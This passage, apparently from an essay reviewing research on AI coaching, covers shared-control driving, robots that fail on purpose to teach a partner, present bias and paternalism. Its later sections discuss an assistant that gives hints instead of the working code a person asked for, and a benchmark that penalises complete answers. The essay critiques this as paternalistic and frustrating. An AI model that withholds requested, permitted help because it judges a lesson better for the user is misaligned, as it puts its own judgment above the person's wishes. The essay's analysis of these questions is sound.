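| Improvement in similarity to an expert | Larger, not significantly | Significantly larger |
| Improvement in smoothness | Larger, not significantly | Significantly larger |
| Collisions during practice | Similarly few | Less than half as many |

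In the parking task, people improved more with the new method than with ordinary blending or practising alone, but the strong effects were mainly for a starting angle they hadn't practised. From that angle, they improved more than seven times as much as people who used ordinary blending. During practice, people using the new method had fewer collisions than those practising alone, but more than those using ordinary blending.

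Everyone had instructions to finish the lap as quickly as possible, so lap time is the fairest test of what they were trying to learn. This holds even if people who practised alone focused on lap time and neglected other parts of good driving, as Srivastava and colleagues suggest. Similarity to an expert is a less neutral measure, because the assistant steered people along paths taken from expert laps.

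Ordinary blending is also a weak baseline, because someone with a fifth of the control can't learn much about what their own steering does. The new method gives back some control where L is high, and the extra control alone might explain its advantage. A fourth group with a lower fixed level of help would have shown whether choosing where to give back control added any benefit.

The case for this kind of coaching is therefore strongest when practising alone is dangerous. A racing driver can crash safely in a simulator, but a learner on a real road would gladly improve less to have half as many collisions. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, is more favourable to coaching itself. It used shared control to identify the skills each student was ready to improve, and then to coach the student in those skills. Coached students generally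 learned smoother racing lines than students who practised alone for the same time.

### Does coaching need two different rewards?

Wang and colleagues argue that coaching is fundamentally a non-cooperative game, meaning that the players have different rewards. The person wants a good score now, and the coach wants them to do well alone later. But players with the same reward can also give up some of it now so that one of them learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this for a person teaching an assistant, and the same reasoning applies when an assistant teaches a person.

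*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that fails on purpose to teach its partner. A person and a robot clear a table together, and both receive a point for each object that ends up in a bin. The robot will knock a bin off the table unless the person moves the bin, and it can't lift the farther of two bottles unless the person empties that bottle first. The person doesn't know either of these things.

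| Robot's action | Person only clears the cups | Person also prepares for the robot's action |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the near bottle | 1 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 4 |

At first the person only clears the cups. After seeing one of the robot's actions go wrong, they learn how to prepare for that action with probability 0.9. If the robot tries to pick up both bottles in each of three rounds, the expected total is

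0 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.99 × 4 = 7.56

Picking up only the near bottle earns 6.78, and doing nothing earns 6. The robot should therefore start with an attempt it expects to fail. With only two rounds, doing nothing would earn 4 and trying both bottles would earn 3.6, so the lesson wouldn't be worth it.

In an experiment with 60 people, robots that planned in this way earned 42% to 52% more reward than robots that assumed people would learn about every action from seeing one. A shared reward can lead a robot to teach its partner, if the game lasts long enough for the teaching to increase the total reward.

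These people were learning to work with the robot, though, not to manage without it. A shared reward favours independence only if the person will sometimes have to work alone. Suppose a student scores 1 in a lesson with full help and 0.5 with partial help. On later tasks without the assistant, they would score 0.4 after full help and 0.7 after partial help. With the assistant, they would score 1 either way. Partial help loses 0.5 in the lesson and gains 0.3 on each later task done alone. Under a shared reward that counts all these scores equally, both players therefore do better with partial help if the student will do at least two later tasks alone.

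If the student will always have the assistant, the shared reward favours full help. The value of independence still favours partial help, because it is calculated as if the help were about to stop. This value also excludes the score during the lesson, so a coach that maximised it would accept many crashes during practice for a small gain in skill. The two rewards therefore reflect different judgements about what matters, and a longer horizon doesn't always make them agree. Srivastava and colleagues' method is closer to the shared reward, because it gives weight to both learning and the current task.

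The difference in rewards also has little effect in Wang and colleagues' training, because they fix how the simulated person behaves and only the coach optimises, as in an assistance game with a fixed person. The simulated person never puts in less effort in the expectation that the coach will correct their mistakes. A simulated person who did would be a much better test of whether coaching has to be non-cooperative.

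Yu, Xu and colleagues (2023) had already combined the two approaches in *COACH*. Their task is a cooperative game with a shared reward, but the teacher has a separate reward for bringing the student's policy closer to an expert's, minus a penalty for teaching. They tested it on 20 people in three groups playing Overcooked, where an efficient strategy is to pass onions across a table instead of carrying them one at a time. Only 17% of the people with a fully helpful teacher discovered this strategy (presumably one person, given the small groups), while most people in the other two groups did. People with the fully helpful teacher later did worse with a new partner than people whose teacher had acted at random.

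The fully helpful teacher played as well as possible for the student's initial ability but ignored the possibility that the student could improve. The experiment is therefore evidence against leaving learning out of the model, whichever reward the assistant has. It isn't evidence against shared rewards.

In a second experiment by Yu and colleagues, people tilted a maze together with a robot. One participant, whose teacher chose exercises at random, found one too difficult and gave up. Wang and colleagues' model of the coaching game leaves out this possibility, because the people in it never quit, however often they fail.

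Designers also have to decide which help to remove when they test what a person can do alone. *CANINE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coach that teaches people to walk through doorways with a robot guide dog. The coach tracks which parts of the task a person finds hardest and explains their mistakes after each attempt. Blindfolded participants learned faster with it than with generic instructions, and a follow-up found that the improvement lasted two weeks. Someone who can't see would still need the dog after training, so the test should remove only the coach.

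The help that most improves a person's score during practice is sometimes also the help that most improves their later score without the assistant. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had full AI help with 15 cancer diagnoses were later right 87.7% of the time without it, compared with 82.4% for people who had less detailed help and 77.8% for people who had none. An assistant rewarded for either score would have given full help.

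### When the person wants easy help now

A conflict can return if the person gives the future less weight than they would on reflection. In the lesson example, suppose the student will do two tasks alone, so partial help loses 0.5 now and gains 0.6 later. If the student gives anything in the future half weight, they value the gain at 0.3 once the lesson begins, which is less than the loss, so they ask for full help. A week earlier, the lesson is also in the future, so they halve both amounts, compare a loss of 0.25 with a gain of 0.3, and choose partial help.

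This is called present bias. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) argues that it affects how people use AI, since they tend to prefer quick actions with immediate feedback to slower planning. The chess players who kept pressing a button they knew was bad for them may be an example.

A student can have different rewards when planning a lesson than when taking it, so a coach that sticks to what the student wanted while planning will seem non-cooperative to them during the lesson. But someone who wants full help because they have a deadline, or because they will never need the skill, isn't necessarily biased. An assistant that sees only the request for an answer can't tell whether the person has such a reason.

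### Who decides that the person should learn?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin suggests that an action is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, they haven't consented to it, and it is done only because it is believed to be good for them. The drone pilots had agreed to be coached, so a coach that let them crash was not being paternalistic. An assistant is probably being paternalistic if it decides that someone who asked for working code ought to learn programming, and gives them hints instead.

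The third condition matters for jobs that affect other people. An airline makes its pilots practise without the autopilot mainly to protect passengers. Even if some pilots object, the requirement isn't paternalistic, because the argument for it doesn't depend on knowing the pilots' interests better than they do. It may still be unreasonable.

The value of independence does not account for whether the person wants to be independent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) instead bases its test on whether the person would, on reflection, endorse relying on the assistant. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the result of the test changes if they have said they want to improve. This seems a better default than always teaching or always answering. But the assistant still has to guess what people would think on reflection, and a company that earns more from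 frequent use has a reason to favour guesses that increase use.

A general rule in favour of teaching can cause problems too. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support people's agency, includes a scale for encouraging learning that deducts 7 points for giving a complete solution. This makes sense for a student who wants to understand a proof, but an assistant trained on that scale for every request would frustrate people who only wanted the answer.

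*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who should define what is good for a person when an AI system resists their short-term wishes, and mentions individuals, communities, companies and democratic institutions as candidates. For learning a skill, the individual usually seems the right choice, if they can choose before the temptation arises. In *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026), a system for workplace training, learners decide when to begin an independent attempt, and the service limits the help they can request for that project only once they have begun. The system does not estimate their skill or decide when they are ready. A student with present bias could use such a limit to keep to a plan they made a week earlier.

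The wish to learn can also be part of the hidden goal in an ordinary assistance game. The assistant would then be unsure whether the person wanted an answer or a lesson, and could ask when knowing was worth the interruption. If people know what they want and stick to it, the assistant doesn't need a separate reward for what they can do alone. When they change their minds halfway through, the designer still has to decide how easily they can lift a limit they set themselves. A limit that is too easy to lift won't help with present bias, but one that can't be lifted will leave someone with a new deadline stuck with a lesson they no longer want.
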